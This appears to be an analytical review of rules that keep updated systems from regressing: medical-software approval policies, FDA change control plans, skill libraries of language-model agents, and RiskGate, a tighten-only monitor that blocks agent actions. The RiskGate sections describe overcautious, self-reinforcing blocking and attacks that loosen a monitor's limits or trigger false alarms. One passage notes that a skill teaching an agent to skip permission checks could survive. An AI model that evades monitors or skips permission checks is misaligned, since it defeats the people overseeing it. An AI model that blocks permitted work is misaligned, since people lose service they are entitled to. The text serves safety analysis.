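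Their main simulation used a diagnostic program with a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Each proposed update was worse by *ε*/2, or 2.5 points, on one measure and better by *ε*/4, or 1.25 points, on the other. The roles then alternated, so two updates in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. Every such update is acceptable relative to the last, since it stays within the margin on one measure and improves the other. Averages over 50 runs of 200 rounds were as follows:

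| Approval policy | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the first model | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every earlier approved model | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

The policy that used only the latest approved model for comparison lost about 7 points on each measure, more than the margin was supposed to allow. The others lost about 1 point. A second policy that used every earlier approved model for comparison, and differed only in how it limited test errors, gave almost the same result.

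Comparing each update with the first model stopped the creep in this simulation but did poorly in another. There, the first model scored only 70%, and the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. Because any score above about 65% counted as close enough to the first model, the policy approved 42 updates in 100 rounds, including some that were worse than the model they replaced, and finished at 75%. The policies that compared updates with the latest model or with every earlier one approved two or three updates and finished at 80%. The latest-model policy probably avoided creep this time because the declining proposals were worse on both measures, so they failed the requirement to improve at least one.

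### What the stricter policies cost

Protection against creep delays good updates. In two further simulations the proposals were mostly improvements. In one, the developer kept retraining the same model on a growing set of data for 40 rounds. In the other, which lasted 20 rounds, each proposal was meant to be 4 points better on both measures than the model in use. The table gives the average sensitivity over all rounds:

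| Approval policy | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first model | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with every earlier approved model | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Keep the first model | 57.4% | 68.2% |

When the available improvements were large, the policy that approved everything made 18 updates and the strictest policy made three. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about the same level, roughly 95% in the first simulation and 80% in the second. The stricter policies therefore delayed the gains, and patients would have had a weaker model in the meantime. When the data grew over time, most of the loss in performance came from requiring any evidence at all before an update. Comparing each update with every earlier model instead of only the latest, with the tighter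 error limits that went with it, lowered performance by another 1.5 points. Refusing all updates reduced performance by far the most.

### Twenty tests at 5%

A rule that forbids every loss can still let losses through, because tests are sometimes wrong. If a test accepts a harmful change 5% of the time, the probability that it accepts at least one of 20 independent harmful changes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single high-confidence test, of the kind used for reinforcement learning policies, does not address this cumulative risk.

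The standard answer is an error budget. If the total risk over 20 tests is to be at most 5%, each test may have an error rate of only 0.25%. This limit on the total holds whether or not the tests are independent. Because each test is stricter, the developer needs about 2.2 times as much data per test to keep an 80% chance of accepting a change that is good by a given amount.

The budget runs out if nobody knows how many updates there will be. A developer could spend half of what remains on each test, but the first would then get 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the tenth only 0.005%, after which almost no realistic amount of data would be enough to approve anything. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting errors within a moving window. Their strict policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-round window to at most 0.2, and returns the budget spent on a test once it leaves the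 window. Since 200 rounds contain about 13 such windows, the guarantee still permits two or three bad approvals on average over the whole run.

Checking against every earlier model uses no extra budget. The policy compares the new model with the earlier ones from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. A bad model can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error rate of one test. A good model, however, has more chances to fail by bad luck.

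The second policy refills the budget when a model proves better than the last benchmark, a previously approved model that was itself a proven improvement. Ordinary approvals do not refill it. If they did, a developer could gain budget by alternating between two models that are each within the margin of the other, without improving anything.

Feng and colleagues concede that none of their policies can control errors indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. They suggest that experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. Each review would act as an outside reset. Software agents that edit their own instructions may propose more changes in a day than a medical device undergoes in years, so they would use up the error budget much sooner.

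### Four references compared

Suppose a system starts at 70%, improves to 80%, and then goes through ten more updates under a tolerance of 5 points. If the measurements are exact, the choice of reference determines how low it can go:

| Reference version | Lowest possible score | Losses it still allows | Good changes it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 30% | Creep of up to 5 points per update | Few, apart from changes with a large temporary drop |
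| The best so far | 75% | A decline in one measure that a combined score hides | Real improvements, after a lucky high score |
| Every earlier version | 75% on each measure | Up to 5 points below the best on every measure at once | Deliberate trade-offs between measures |
| A fixed original | 65% | All later gains, plus 5 points | Few, once the system is well above the original |

Comparing each update with every earlier version gives the most protection when several measures matter, because a gain on one cannot offset a large loss on another. It blocks such a trade even when a hospital has good reasons to want fewer false alarms and would accept much lower sensitivity. Comparing only with the original version takes little storage and uses a baseline that never drifts, but it protects less and less as the system improves. A designer can add a comparison with the previous version to catch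 sudden drops, though the system can still lose its gains in small steps.

Comparing each update with the previous version can also be safe if the tolerance shrinks each time. If the first update may lose 2.5 points, the second 1.25 and so on, the total loss can never reach 5. This has the same weakness as a shrinking error budget, because after a few updates the tolerance is too small to measure.

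### When the patients change

All these comparisons assume that a model that was better last year is still better now. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the ranking keeps changing. The proposed models were worse than the current one on average but better at certain moments, when the strict policy sometimes approved them. Sensitivity under that policy ended at 63%, compared with 77% if the first model had never been replaced.

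Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval policies side by side, from one that approves everything to one that approves nothing, and weights each one's influence on the predictions. After each round, the method multiplies each policy's weight by *e* to the power −*λ* × loss, where *λ* sets the speed of learning, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With *λ* = 1.6, the weight of a policy with a loss of 0.1 grows by a factor of 1.38 per round relative to that of a policy with a loss of 0.3, or about 25-fold over ten such rounds.

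The method may also abstain, leaving the decision to someone else and incurring a fixed loss *δ*. This gives it a reference that does not drift. One of the policies always abstains, so the method can fall back on it when every model does badly. Feng proved that the average loss then stays below *δ* + *ε*, provided the patient population changes by no more than a known amount per round. In the simulations *ε* was 0.6*δ*, so the guarantee allowed an average loss up to 60% higher than that of always abstaining, and the loss in any single round could be higher still.

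In tests on hospital records from 2009 to 2019, models predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose gradually from 0.08 to 0.10, while Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but nobody could have known this in advance. In tests on a decade of Yelp reviews, models predicted the star rating from the text. The unchanged model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, and Feng's method did almost as well as the best fixed policy. The hospital had randomly shifted the dates in its records to protect privacy, which probably hid some of the real drift. The method also needs correct outcomes for a sample of patients in every round, and some diagnoses take years to confirm.

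### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA used to require a new review for significant changes to learning software. In a 2019 discussion paper, it proposed letting manufacturers describe changes in advance and then make them without further review. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the paper gave no specific rules for approving these changes. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 as the "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

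Under that guidance, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their impact. The impact assessment should compare the device with each modification against the device without any of them. It should also cover how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. The guidance therefore addresses cumulative change, using the version the FDA authorized as the reference rather than the latest release. Similarly, when a new device reaches the market by comparison with an older one that has a change control plan, the law allows comparison only with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This keeps gradual decline under one plan from lowering the standard for the next product, although a newly cleared device can become a reference for later ones.

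The guidance sets no numerical limit on the total loss and no error budget for a series of updates. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them before it authorizes the plan. If a plan listed an acceptable combined impact but its test protocol compared each release only with the one before, the device's performance could still creep downward after authorization. Preventing this depends on the reviewer noticing which version the protocol names as the reference.

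## Skill libraries of language-model agents: active caps and retirement on results, 2023 to 2026

A language-model agent can keep learning while its weights stay fixed by saving skills, which are short notes or programs that it retrieves for similar tasks. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft in 2023, saved working programs as skills, and its library only grew. Later systems improved how agents write and find skills, but few removed any. Zhang and colleagues compared their system, Ratchet, with 13 others and found that none of the others fully implemented either a cap on active skills or retirement based on results.

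### How a growing library can harm an agent

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Library Drift* that unhelpful notes do harm in combination, even though each one looks harmless because the agent can ignore it. They say that a library has drifted when the agent's expected pass rate with the library is lower than *p*₀, the same model's pass rate with no skills.

In this account, the agent keeps adding skills without checking whether they help. As the library grows, near-copies and outdated skills crowd useful ones out of the search results, and the model follows a bad skill and fails. The cause is hard to identify because the record shows only that the task failed, which could also happen if the task was hard, and each skill may look reasonable when read on its own.

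They distinguish three forms of drift. Bloat is the one just described. In erosion, the agent removes useful skills faster than it writes new ones. In stagnation, the skills never reach the model. Their experiments produced erosion and stagnation but not bloat, which is what a cap is supposed to prevent. As indirect evidence of bloat, they cite SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark in which skills written by people raised success by 16.2 percentage points and skills written by models did not raise it. Bloat could explain that difference, but so could models writing poor skills.

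### One round of Ratchet

Zhang and colleagues tested Ratchet on 100 short programming tasks, 60 for training and 40 for testing. They drew these from a set of 378 after discarding about 273 that the model, Claude Opus 4.7, had solved in all five trial runs. The model had one attempt at each task and could not run its code.

The same model plays every role in the loop. Each round has five steps:

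1. The model attempts the 40 test tasks. For each one, a router picks one active skill or none. If the library has more than 20 active skills, two search methods each propose ten, and the router chooses from those.
2. The model attempts the 60 training tasks in the same way.
3. A critic reads the training failures, names the pattern behind each one, and judges whether the skill helped or hurt.
4. If at least three failures from the last six rounds share a pattern that no active skill covers, a writer produces a new skill of up to 1,500 characters. It explains when the skill applies, what to keep in mind, which mistakes to avoid and what to check at the end. The writer follows a fixed guide and adds at most two skills per round.
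5. A curator retires any skill that scores −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. If a new skill would take the library above its cap of 50, the curator removes the skill with the lowest score.

Ratchet also has a non-regression rule, which counts a round as a regression if its test score is more than 0.10 below the best so far. After five regressions in a row, Ratchet restores the library from the best round. The 40 test tasks are therefore not entirely separate from the learning, because their scores help decide which library is kept.

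### What raised the pass rate

Across three runs of 100 rounds each, the average pass rate on the test tasks rose from 0.258 in the first round (about 10 tasks in 40) to 0.584 over the last ten rounds (about 23 in 40). The full loop made 43% more model calls than a control run in which the router never supplied a skill.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the gain, which is the average of the last ten rounds minus the average of the first ten, and its spread across three runs.

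| Change to the standard system | Gain | Best round | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.328 ± 0.018 | 0.658 | 50 |
| Never give the model a skill | +0.002 ± 0.005 | 0.375 | 42 |
| Always use the top search result | +0.077 ± 0.065 | 0.492 | 42 |
| Remove the writing guide | +0.187 ± 0.036 | 0.592 | 50 |
| Retire after 20 trials at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 ± 0.010 | 0.433 | 2 |
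| Don't merge similar failure patterns | +0.374 ± 0.023 | 0.708 | 50 |
| Don't check whether a skill already covers the pattern | +0.363 ± 0.033 | 0.700 | 50 |
| Double the cap to 100 | +0.317 ± 0.110 | 0.650 | 100 |
| Rewrite the guide every ten rounds | +0.372 ± 0.017 | 0.725 | 50 |

The skills clearly helped, since the gain of 0.328 is far larger than the variation between runs and fell to 0.002 when the model saw no skills. It is less clear that the cap and retirement were responsible, because no run removed the cap or switched off retirement. In *Library Drift*, Zhang and colleagues describe the +0.002 as the result "without governance", but in that run the program still wrote and removed skills as usual and only withheld them from the model.

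Apart from harsh retirement and having no skills at all, the changes that reduced the gain most were to other parts of the system. The gain fell by 0.251 when the router could no longer reject a search result. It fell by only 0.141 without the writing guide, although Zhang and colleagues call the guide the most valuable component. The two filters against duplicates were unnecessary. The gain was slightly higher without them, but the difference was too small to count as an improvement with only three runs. Rewriting the guide every ten rounds also made little difference to the gain, and it lengthened a run from 6.5 to 10.1 hours.

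Doubling the cap left the average gain almost unchanged but made it vary much more between runs. The three runs gained 0.172, 0.340 and 0.440, compared with 0.303, 0.340 and 0.343 under the standard cap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cap mainly controls variance and did not really constrain a library of this size. But the library was full at the end under both caps, so the cap must have been forcing skills out.

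The published counts suggest that the cap forced out many skills. In an average run, the model used skills on about 4,300 training attempts and on 73% of the 4,000 test attempts, or about 7,200 times. That is enough for at most 72 skills to reach 100 trials each, yet Ratchet retired 89. At least 17 were therefore retired before reaching the 100-trial evidence floor, most likely because the library was full. The true number is probably much higher, because the 50 skills that remained also accounted for some of the trials.

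The retirement rule applies to a skill only after 100 trials, but the cap, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has no such minimum. A new skill that fails its first task scores −1, the lowest possible score, so it is first in line for removal when the library is full.

### Two skills left

In the harshest setting, the curator could retire a skill after 20 trials if its score was zero or lower. By round 30, only two skills were still active. The pass rate barely reflected this loss, because when the router chose no skill, the model performed as it would have without a library. The router supplied a skill on only 19% of test tasks, compared with 73% in the standard system.

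Performance fell slightly in all three runs, by 0.005, 0.027 and 0.025. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that harsh retirement is actively harmful. But the average loss of 0.019 is less than one test task in 40, and three runs are too few to rule out chance. There is much stronger evidence that harsh retirement destroyed nearly all of the benefit of having a library.

The paper's explanation is that, with only 20 trials, a skill whose true contribution lies between −0.44 and 0 may by bad luck have a poor early record and be lost. But a skill with a negative contribution makes the model worse, so losing it should help.

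The threshold explains the result better. A skill scores above zero only if it succeeds more than half the time, on tasks that the model alone solves about a quarter of the time. A skill that raised the pass rate from 0.26 to 0.40 would be very useful, yet the curator would have an 87% chance of retiring it at its twentieth trial. Even a skill that raised the pass rate to 0.60 would have about a one-in-four chance of being retired at that point. The curator applied the rule correctly, but most useful skills could not reach the required success rate.

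### A best score that includes luck

The control run without skills also shows why the best round so far is a poor reference. The model could not improve in that run, and its pass rate stayed between about 0.25 and 0.30. But some of its 100 rounds were lucky, and its best round reached 0.375, or 15 of 40 tasks, in all three runs.

If a system that averages 11 correct answers has had such a round, every later round with ten or fewer counts as a regression. If 40% of rounds are that low, the chance of five in a row at some point in the next 100 rounds is nearly one in two. Ratchet would then restore an old library purely by chance. The standard system had a similar problem at higher scores. Its best round averaged 0.658, so a score below 0.558 counted as a regression, and its late average of 0.584 was only one test task above that threshold.

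Waiting for five regressions makes false rollbacks rarer but leaves the inflated reference in place. Comparing ten-round averages, which vary much less, could fix this. The rollback stayed on in every ablation, so nobody knows whether it helped.

Luck also inflates the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether the method works for agents that browse files and run tests. They chose 150 problems that the agent, Claude Code, had failed at least once in five trial runs, and kept 60 for testing. The agent solved 65% of these at the start and 87% in its best round out of 20, averaged over three runs. Even an agent that never improved would have a best round above its average. If its results varied like independent coin tosses, its best round would be expected to reach about 76%. Results on real tasks vary less, because some tasks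 are nearly always easy or nearly always hard, so luck probably explains less than half of the 22-point rise. The study had no control run without skills, which would have helped measure the effect of luck.

### A floor under the pass rate

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that the cap and the retirement rule together limit how far a library can drift. If *C* is the cap, −*τ* is the score at which a skill is retired, *ε* is the possible error in a skill's score after 100 trials, and *δ* is the chance that the error is larger than that, their bound is

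expected pass rate ≥ *p*₀ − (*τ* + *ε*) − *Cδ*.

With probability at least 1 − *Cδ*, the score of every active skill is within *ε* of its true value. The curator keeps only skills that score above −*τ*, so the true contribution of each is above −*τ* − *ε*. The model therefore loses at most *τ* + *ε* on any task where it uses a skill, and nothing on the others. With *τ* = 0.10, *C* = 50 and *δ* = 0.001, Zhang and colleagues calculate *ε* as 0.20, so the pass rate can fall at most 0.35 below *p*₀.

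The paper describes this bound as loose. On the paper's programming tasks, the bound gives no information, because 0.258 − 0.35 is negative and a pass rate can't be below zero. According to an independent check that is not in the paper, the proof also doesn't apply to the system that was built.

The main fault is that the curator measures the wrong quantity. Let *q* be the pass rate when the model uses a given skill. The proof needs the skill's contribution, *q* − *p*₀. The score is successes minus failures divided by trials, so it estimates *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, and *p*₀ does not appear in it. The difference can reverse the verdict:

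| Pass rate without the skill | Pass rate with it | True contribution | Expected score | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.40 | +0.14 | −0.20 | Retired |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0 | Kept |

The helpful skill in the first row has an 87% chance of being at or below −0.10 at its hundredth trial. The harmful skill in the second row has an 82% chance of staying above −0.10. The first row uses the starting pass rate on the programming tasks, and the second uses the starting pass rate on SWE-bench Verified.

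The error term is also too small. The figure of 0.20 comes from a formula for results that range from 0 to 1, but each trial here adds −1 or 1 to the score. That range is twice as wide, so *ε* is about 0.39 and the total margin is 0.54.

Third, the proof covers only skills that have had at least 100 trials. Ratchet admitted about 139 skills in a run and used them about 7,200 times, an average of 52 trials each. At least 67 of the skills, nearly half, never reached 100 trials.

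A skill's contribution also may not reflect its effect on the tasks it is used for, because the contribution is averaged over all tasks, while the router chooses where to use the skill. A skill that helps on half the tasks and hurts equally on the other half contributes nothing on average, but it could still do harm if the router mostly used it on the tasks it hurts.

The retirement rule supports a weaker guarantee, a minimum pass rate that doesn't depend on how well the model performs without the skill. A skill with 100 trials stays only if it succeeded in more than 45% of them, so its true pass rate is very likely above 25.5% on the tasks where the router uses it. This guarantee is less useful for better models. It rules out almost any loss for a model that solves 26% of tasks unaided, but a surviving skill could cut the pass rate of a model that solves 65% by almost 40 points.

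The low use of each skill is a likely reason Ratchet did so well despite a rule that retires helpful skills. Few skills can have had 100 trials in the early rounds, when the pass rate was low and the threshold would have done the most damage. By the end, at a pass rate of 0.584, a typical skill would have scored about +0.17 and been in little danger of being retired.

These experiments and the later systems below measure task success but not safety. If a skill taught an agent to skip a permission check or overwrite a file without asking, and the agent solved more tasks as a result, these rules would keep the skill.

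### Measuring a skill by leaving it out

The direct way to estimate *q* − *p*₀ is to attempt the same task with and without the skill. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses this comparison in a method called TrackRL. Unlike Ratchet, TrackRL also trains the model's weights, and its training already includes eight attempts at each task. For each attempt, the program decides whether to include each retrieved skill by a separate coin toss.

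Suppose that five of the eight attempts include a skill and four of them succeed, while one of the three attempts without it succeeds. The difference in success rate is 4/5 − 1/3, or 0.47. Both groups face the same task, so an easy task cannot make a skill look good. Because the program tosses a coin for each skill separately, a useless skill cannot keep being credited for the effect of a useful one that the search retrieves alongside it. A single comparison is very noisy, so the program averages over many and gives more weight to those with enough attempts both with and without the skill. It also reduces the weight of old comparisons by 2% per training step, because the model keeps changing.

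TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only if the skill has at least ten comparisons and its estimated effect is below zero by more than two standard errors. For example, it deleted one skill at step 91, when the estimated effect had reached −0.11. TrackRL retires a skill as unnecessary if the estimated effect is zero or less and the model reliably succeeds without the skill. It retired one such skill at step 39, after the model's estimated success rate without that skill had risen from 0.5 to 0.97.

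A threshold of two standard errors is reasonable for a single test, because a skill with no effect has a roughly 2% to 4% chance of failing by bad luck. But TrackRL repeats the test during training, so the risk accumulates, as it did for repeated updates to medical software. A wrong removal is also hard to undo, because TrackRL rejects any new skill that closely resembles one it removed as harmful.

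Each of TrackRL's two collections of skills is supposed to hold at most 300, but the program can evict a skill to make room only if that skill has had ten comparisons and shows no benefit. When too few skills met this condition, the library grew past its limit. Protecting untested skills in this way makes the size of its library unpredictable. Ratchet instead always enforces its cap, but can remove a skill on almost no evidence. Most of the skills that left TrackRL's library were evicted to make room, while harmful removals and retirements were rare.

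Unlike the Ratchet experiments, this one included a version that added skills but never removed any. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a potato and putting it in the fridge. With its library, the full method solved 78.1% of 128 test games, and the version without removals solved 71.9%. The difference is eight games, which could be chance. When the experimenters took the library away at test time, the full method solved 72.7% and the other version solved 53.1%, or 25 fewer games. The same training with no skills reached 58.6%. Keeping every skill seems to have made the model dependent on the library, a weakness that doesn't show up while the library is available.

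The results also depend on which model writes the skills. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the skills for the figures above. When Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote them, the full method solved 68.8% of the games with its library and 65.6% without it.

Which model wrote the skills mattered far more for SkillRL, an earlier method that never removes skills, tested in the same experiments for comparison. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the skills, SkillRL solved 62.1% of the games with its library and 42.1% without it. When Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote them, it solved only 11.7% with the library and 20.3% without it, and the gap was slightly wider in rooms that were not part of its training. In that case the library made the trained model worse, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by drift. The comparison cannot separate the harm caused by keeping every skill from the harm caused by writing poor ones.

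### Skills that go out of date

A skill can also become harmful after a long good record. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, examined 318 retired skills from earlier training runs and found that 57.2% had once been rated stable, the highest grade. They call this delayed obsolescence. On average, a retired skill's success rate peaked at 0.67 and then fell by 0.28. The most common cause was rigidity. The model had improved during training, and a fixed procedure that used to guide it now hindered it.

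The SkillForge method gives every skill one of four states: trial, active, stable or retired. A skill becomes stable when its success rate reaches 0.7 and loses that status when the rate falls below a second, lower threshold. It can be retired below 0.4. The gap between the thresholds for gaining and losing stable status is a form of hysteresis, intended to protect proven skills from brief dips in success rate.

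Stable status gives a skill limited protection from retirement, because the program checks for demotion just before it checks for retirement. A stable skill whose success rate has fallen below 0.4 can therefore lose its status and its place in the library in the same cycle. The gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds still stops skills from flipping between the active and stable states. Stable status also protects a skill when the library is full, because only active skills can then be removed.

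SkillForge calculates a skill's success rate over all its past uses, so the rate changes slowly. This gives more protection but also delays the removal of skills that have become unreliable. If a skill with 140 successes in 200 uses, a rate of 0.7, starts to succeed only 20% of the time, its overall rate takes another 300 uses to fall to 0.4. Supervisors in switching control had the same problem with costs that never fell. TrackRL avoids it by discounting comparisons as they age, so that each loses half its weight in about 34 training steps.

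SkillForge also ignores how well the model would do without the skill, which is the main fault of Ratchet's score. If a model solves 90% of its tasks without a skill, a skill with a 60% success rate is probably harmful, yet SkillForge would keep it. Ge and colleagues compared their retirement decisions with an estimate that leaves out one skill at a time, and the two agreed in 93% of cases. That is reassuring about the skills that were retired, but a skill that should have been retired and was not would be easy to miss.

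When Ge and colleagues turned off both retirement and the cap, success fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.4% on household tasks, from 78.4% to 75.9% on a simulated shopping site, and from 48.7% to 47.9% on questions that require a search. The libraries ended up about 30% larger, but at this scale the extra size does not seem to do much damage. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

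### Checking a change before it enters the library

Retirement happens after a skill has affected the agent's work. *SELM* describes a system that also tests each revised library before using it. The model's weights stay fixed, as in Ratchet, and the active set holds at most 30 skills. After each batch of training tasks, a model proposes new skills, edits and deletions. The system tests the revised library on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if it scores higher than the current one. Final results come from a third set, so the published score is not based on the tasks used to choose the library.

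The test before entry had the largest effect of any single part. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.5% with the full system and 42.5% without the test. With no skills at all, it scored 44.3%, which is 1.8 points higher than with the untested library. This is also drift, but the difference is much smaller than the one for SkillRL.

SELM's retirement rule is weaker than it looks. Each skill has a usefulness score, a moving average of the rewards on tasks where the model used it, and is removed from the library if the score drops below 0.05. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the skills in one finished library mostly scored around 0.43. A skill at that level would fall below the threshold after five batches in a row without any reward. Skills can also be removed by vote: a model that reads the agent's attempts can raise or lower a skill's confidence, and the skill is removed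 when its confidence is no longer positive. In the one run with published counts, all three retired skills were removed this way. The votes depend on a model's judgment of the attempts, so this is only partly retirement on measured results.

When the experimenters turned off SELM's graveyard, which stops the names of retired skills from returning, the score on the spreadsheet tasks fell to 50.4%. But the graveyard holds at most 50 names, so retirement is one-way only until the list is full. After that, the program drops a name for each new one it adds, and a dropped name can return.

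*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to changes in existing skills. Each skill comes with a checklist of observable behavior, such as steps the agent must take or avoid, and an attempt that satisfies the checklist should succeed. If such an attempt fails, the checklist is probably too loose, and if an attempt violates the checklist but succeeds, the checklist is probably too strict. In either case, a model proposes a revision.

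The program then applies the old and new checklists to recorded attempts. Under a zero-tolerance non-regression rule, the new one must not disagree with the outcomes more often than the old one, reject more of the successful attempts, or have a lower balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). Suppose the record contains ten successes and ten failures, and the old checklist accepts eight of the successes and four of the failures, making six errors. A revision that accepts seven successes and one failure makes only four errors, but the program rejects it because it misses one more success.

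Ma and colleagues report success rates of 95.3% on ALFWorld and 85.9% on the shopping site. SkillForge reached 92.4% and 78.4% on the same benchmarks, but the systems differ in too many ways to tell from these results which rule is better.

The zero tolerance prevents creep only for attempts still on record. The store has a fixed size, so old attempts drop out, and a revision can then undo what an earlier one got right without failing the test. A revision can change both the skill's procedure and its checklist, but the recorded attempts come from agents that followed earlier versions. The program can therefore use them only to test whether the new checklist sorts old attempts correctly. The agent has to try the new procedure to find out whether it helps.

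## Safety policies that software may tighten but not relax, 2025 and 2026

RiskGate, which includes Marín and Chaudhary's tighten-only controller, supervises an agent by adapting the limits on what the agent may do, without changing the agent's skills or instructions. It checks every action the agent proposes and blocks those that break a limit.

One of RiskGate's limits is on drift in the mix of tools the agent uses. In the paper's example, an agent's calls are normally about 69% balance checks, 20% transfers and 11% account changes. RiskGate uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the recent mix differs from the normal one, and blocks further actions if the result is above 0.085 bits. A mix of 50%, 35% and 15% gives 0.11 bits, so RiskGate would block further actions.

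### Why a permitted move always exists

Each proposed action goes through a series of checks. A check can change the verdict from "allow" to "block", but no later check can change it back. Suppose an agent tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each below the $5,000 that would require a second approval. The checks on single actions pass the fifth transfer, but a check on the whole sequence blocks it, and the block stands. The rule applies only within one decision, since the next action starts with a new verdict.

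The ratchet over time is in a separate controller called the Autopilot. It adjusts four thresholds: two for drift, one for how unequally RiskGate blocks different groups of customers, and one for an emergency switch. If *u* is the list of current thresholds and lower means stricter, the Autopilot's permitted moves are

*R* = {*u*′ : *u*′ ≤ *u*} ∪ {STOP},

where the inequality has to hold for all four thresholds and none may go below its floor. Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within bounds, calls this a regulation map. Leaving the thresholds alone is always permitted, because *u* ≤ *u*. Stopping the agent is permitted too, even when every threshold is at its floor, so the Autopilot never runs out of moves.

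Marín and Chaudhary use this to prove that the Autopilot can always keep the system in an acceptable state, by leaving the thresholds alone while the limits hold and stopping the agent when a limit is about to fail. But the proof counts a stopped agent as acceptable, so a program that stopped every agent at its first action would also satisfy the theorem. They call the theorem "deliberately weak". A stronger one would show that the agent can keep working within its limits. For that to be true, tightening the thresholds would have to pull the agent's behaviour back faster than it drifts, which they have not tested.

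### An attacker who wants a looser limit

The rule is one-way because an attacker might otherwise get the software to relax the policy. RiskGate measures the safety margin for drift as (*τ* − *D*)/*τ*, where *D* is the drift and *τ* its threshold. With *D* = 0.08 and *τ* = 0.085, the margin is 6%. If an attacker got the software to raise *τ* to 0.16, the margin would be 50%, even though the agent's behavior had not changed.

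Marín and Chaudhary add that wrongly blocking an action is less harmful than wrongly allowing one, because a person can review and release a blocked action, but nobody can recall leaked data. This is reasonable for most payments, but a delayed medical authorization can also do permanent harm. They concede that the rule is the weakest part of their theory, because it removes one known attack without limiting how wrong the risk estimates can be under others. The rule also allows the opposite attack, in which someone deliberately sets off alarms until the Autopilot stops the agent.

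RiskGate as a whole is not strictly tighten-only, because a separate learning program picks drift thresholds from seven or eight candidates and may choose a looser one. The program earns 1.5 points for a correct block and 0.5 for correctly allowing an action, and loses 1 for a missed anomaly and 2 for a wrongful block. If *p* is the probability that an action is anomalous, blocking earns 1.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and allowing earns 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*, so blocking scores higher only when *p* is above one half. A learner that maximized these points would let through an action with a 49% chance of being anomalous, so the numbers are not cautious, although the paper presents them that way.

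Marín and Chaudhary accept this route to looser limits because it is slow and depends on evidence. Investigators confirm the outcomes hours to months later, so an attacker would have to deceive them as well. Only an operator can directly reverse the Autopilot's own tightening.

### Strict limits that justify themselves

Over-restriction can reinforce itself. When RiskGate has little data on a group of customers, it may set stricter thresholds for them. The stricter thresholds block more of those customers' actions, the blocks are recorded as anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the thresholds. This feedback works in the opposite direction to that of the alarm limit that rose after quiet weeks.

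In the paper's example, an agent handles 500 loan applications. The share it blocks rises from 12% to 38% for a minority group and stays at 12% for everyone else. The Autopilot acts at application 300, when the gap is about 16 percentage points. A standard significance test would have detected the gap 108 applications later.

The paper's description of this response as pure tightening is hard to accept. By application 300, the system is blocking about 28% of the minority group's applications. To close the gap, it must block fewer of these or more of everyone else's. The response includes a heavier penalty for wrongful blocks, which pushes the learner towards blocking less. Tightening the limit on unequal treatment therefore loosens the limit on risk, and a tighten-only rule doesn't determine which limit should take priority.

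The Autopilot can also react to its own tightening as if it were drift. If drift stays at 0.06, lowering the threshold from 0.085 to 0.07 cuts the margin from 29% to 14%, and lowering it to 0.06 cuts the margin to zero. RiskGate combines its margins into an index and uses the last 50 readings to forecast when the index will reach zero. The Autopilot tightens if that is too soon. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the forecast cannot separate real drift from the effect of tightening, and they consider the resulting pessimism an error on the safe side. But one tightening could trigger another until the thresholds reach their floors and the Autopilot stops a harmless agent.

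The paper has no quantitative evaluation, so how often this would happen is unknown. Its two worked examples use assumed numbers, and it reports no measured detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other systems.

### A limit that falls after every false alarm

An invented example shows how quickly such a limit can block an agent's useful work. Software scores 1,000 payments a week for risk. All are legitimate, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The software blocks any payment that scores above the limit, which starts at 80. It lowers the limit by 0.1 after each block because each block counts as evidence of danger.

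Let *z* be the number of standard deviations between the limit and the average score, and *Q*(*z*) the share of scores above the limit. The software makes 1,000*Q*(*z*) blocks a week, and each lowers *z* by 0.01, so on average

*z*′ = −10*Q*(*z*).

The lower the limit, the more payments exceed it and the faster it falls:

| Limit | Weeks since the start | Legitimate payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
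| 80 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 77.4 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 74 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 70 | 23.1 | 2.3% |
| 60 | 24.9 | 16% |
| 50 | 25.2 | 50% |

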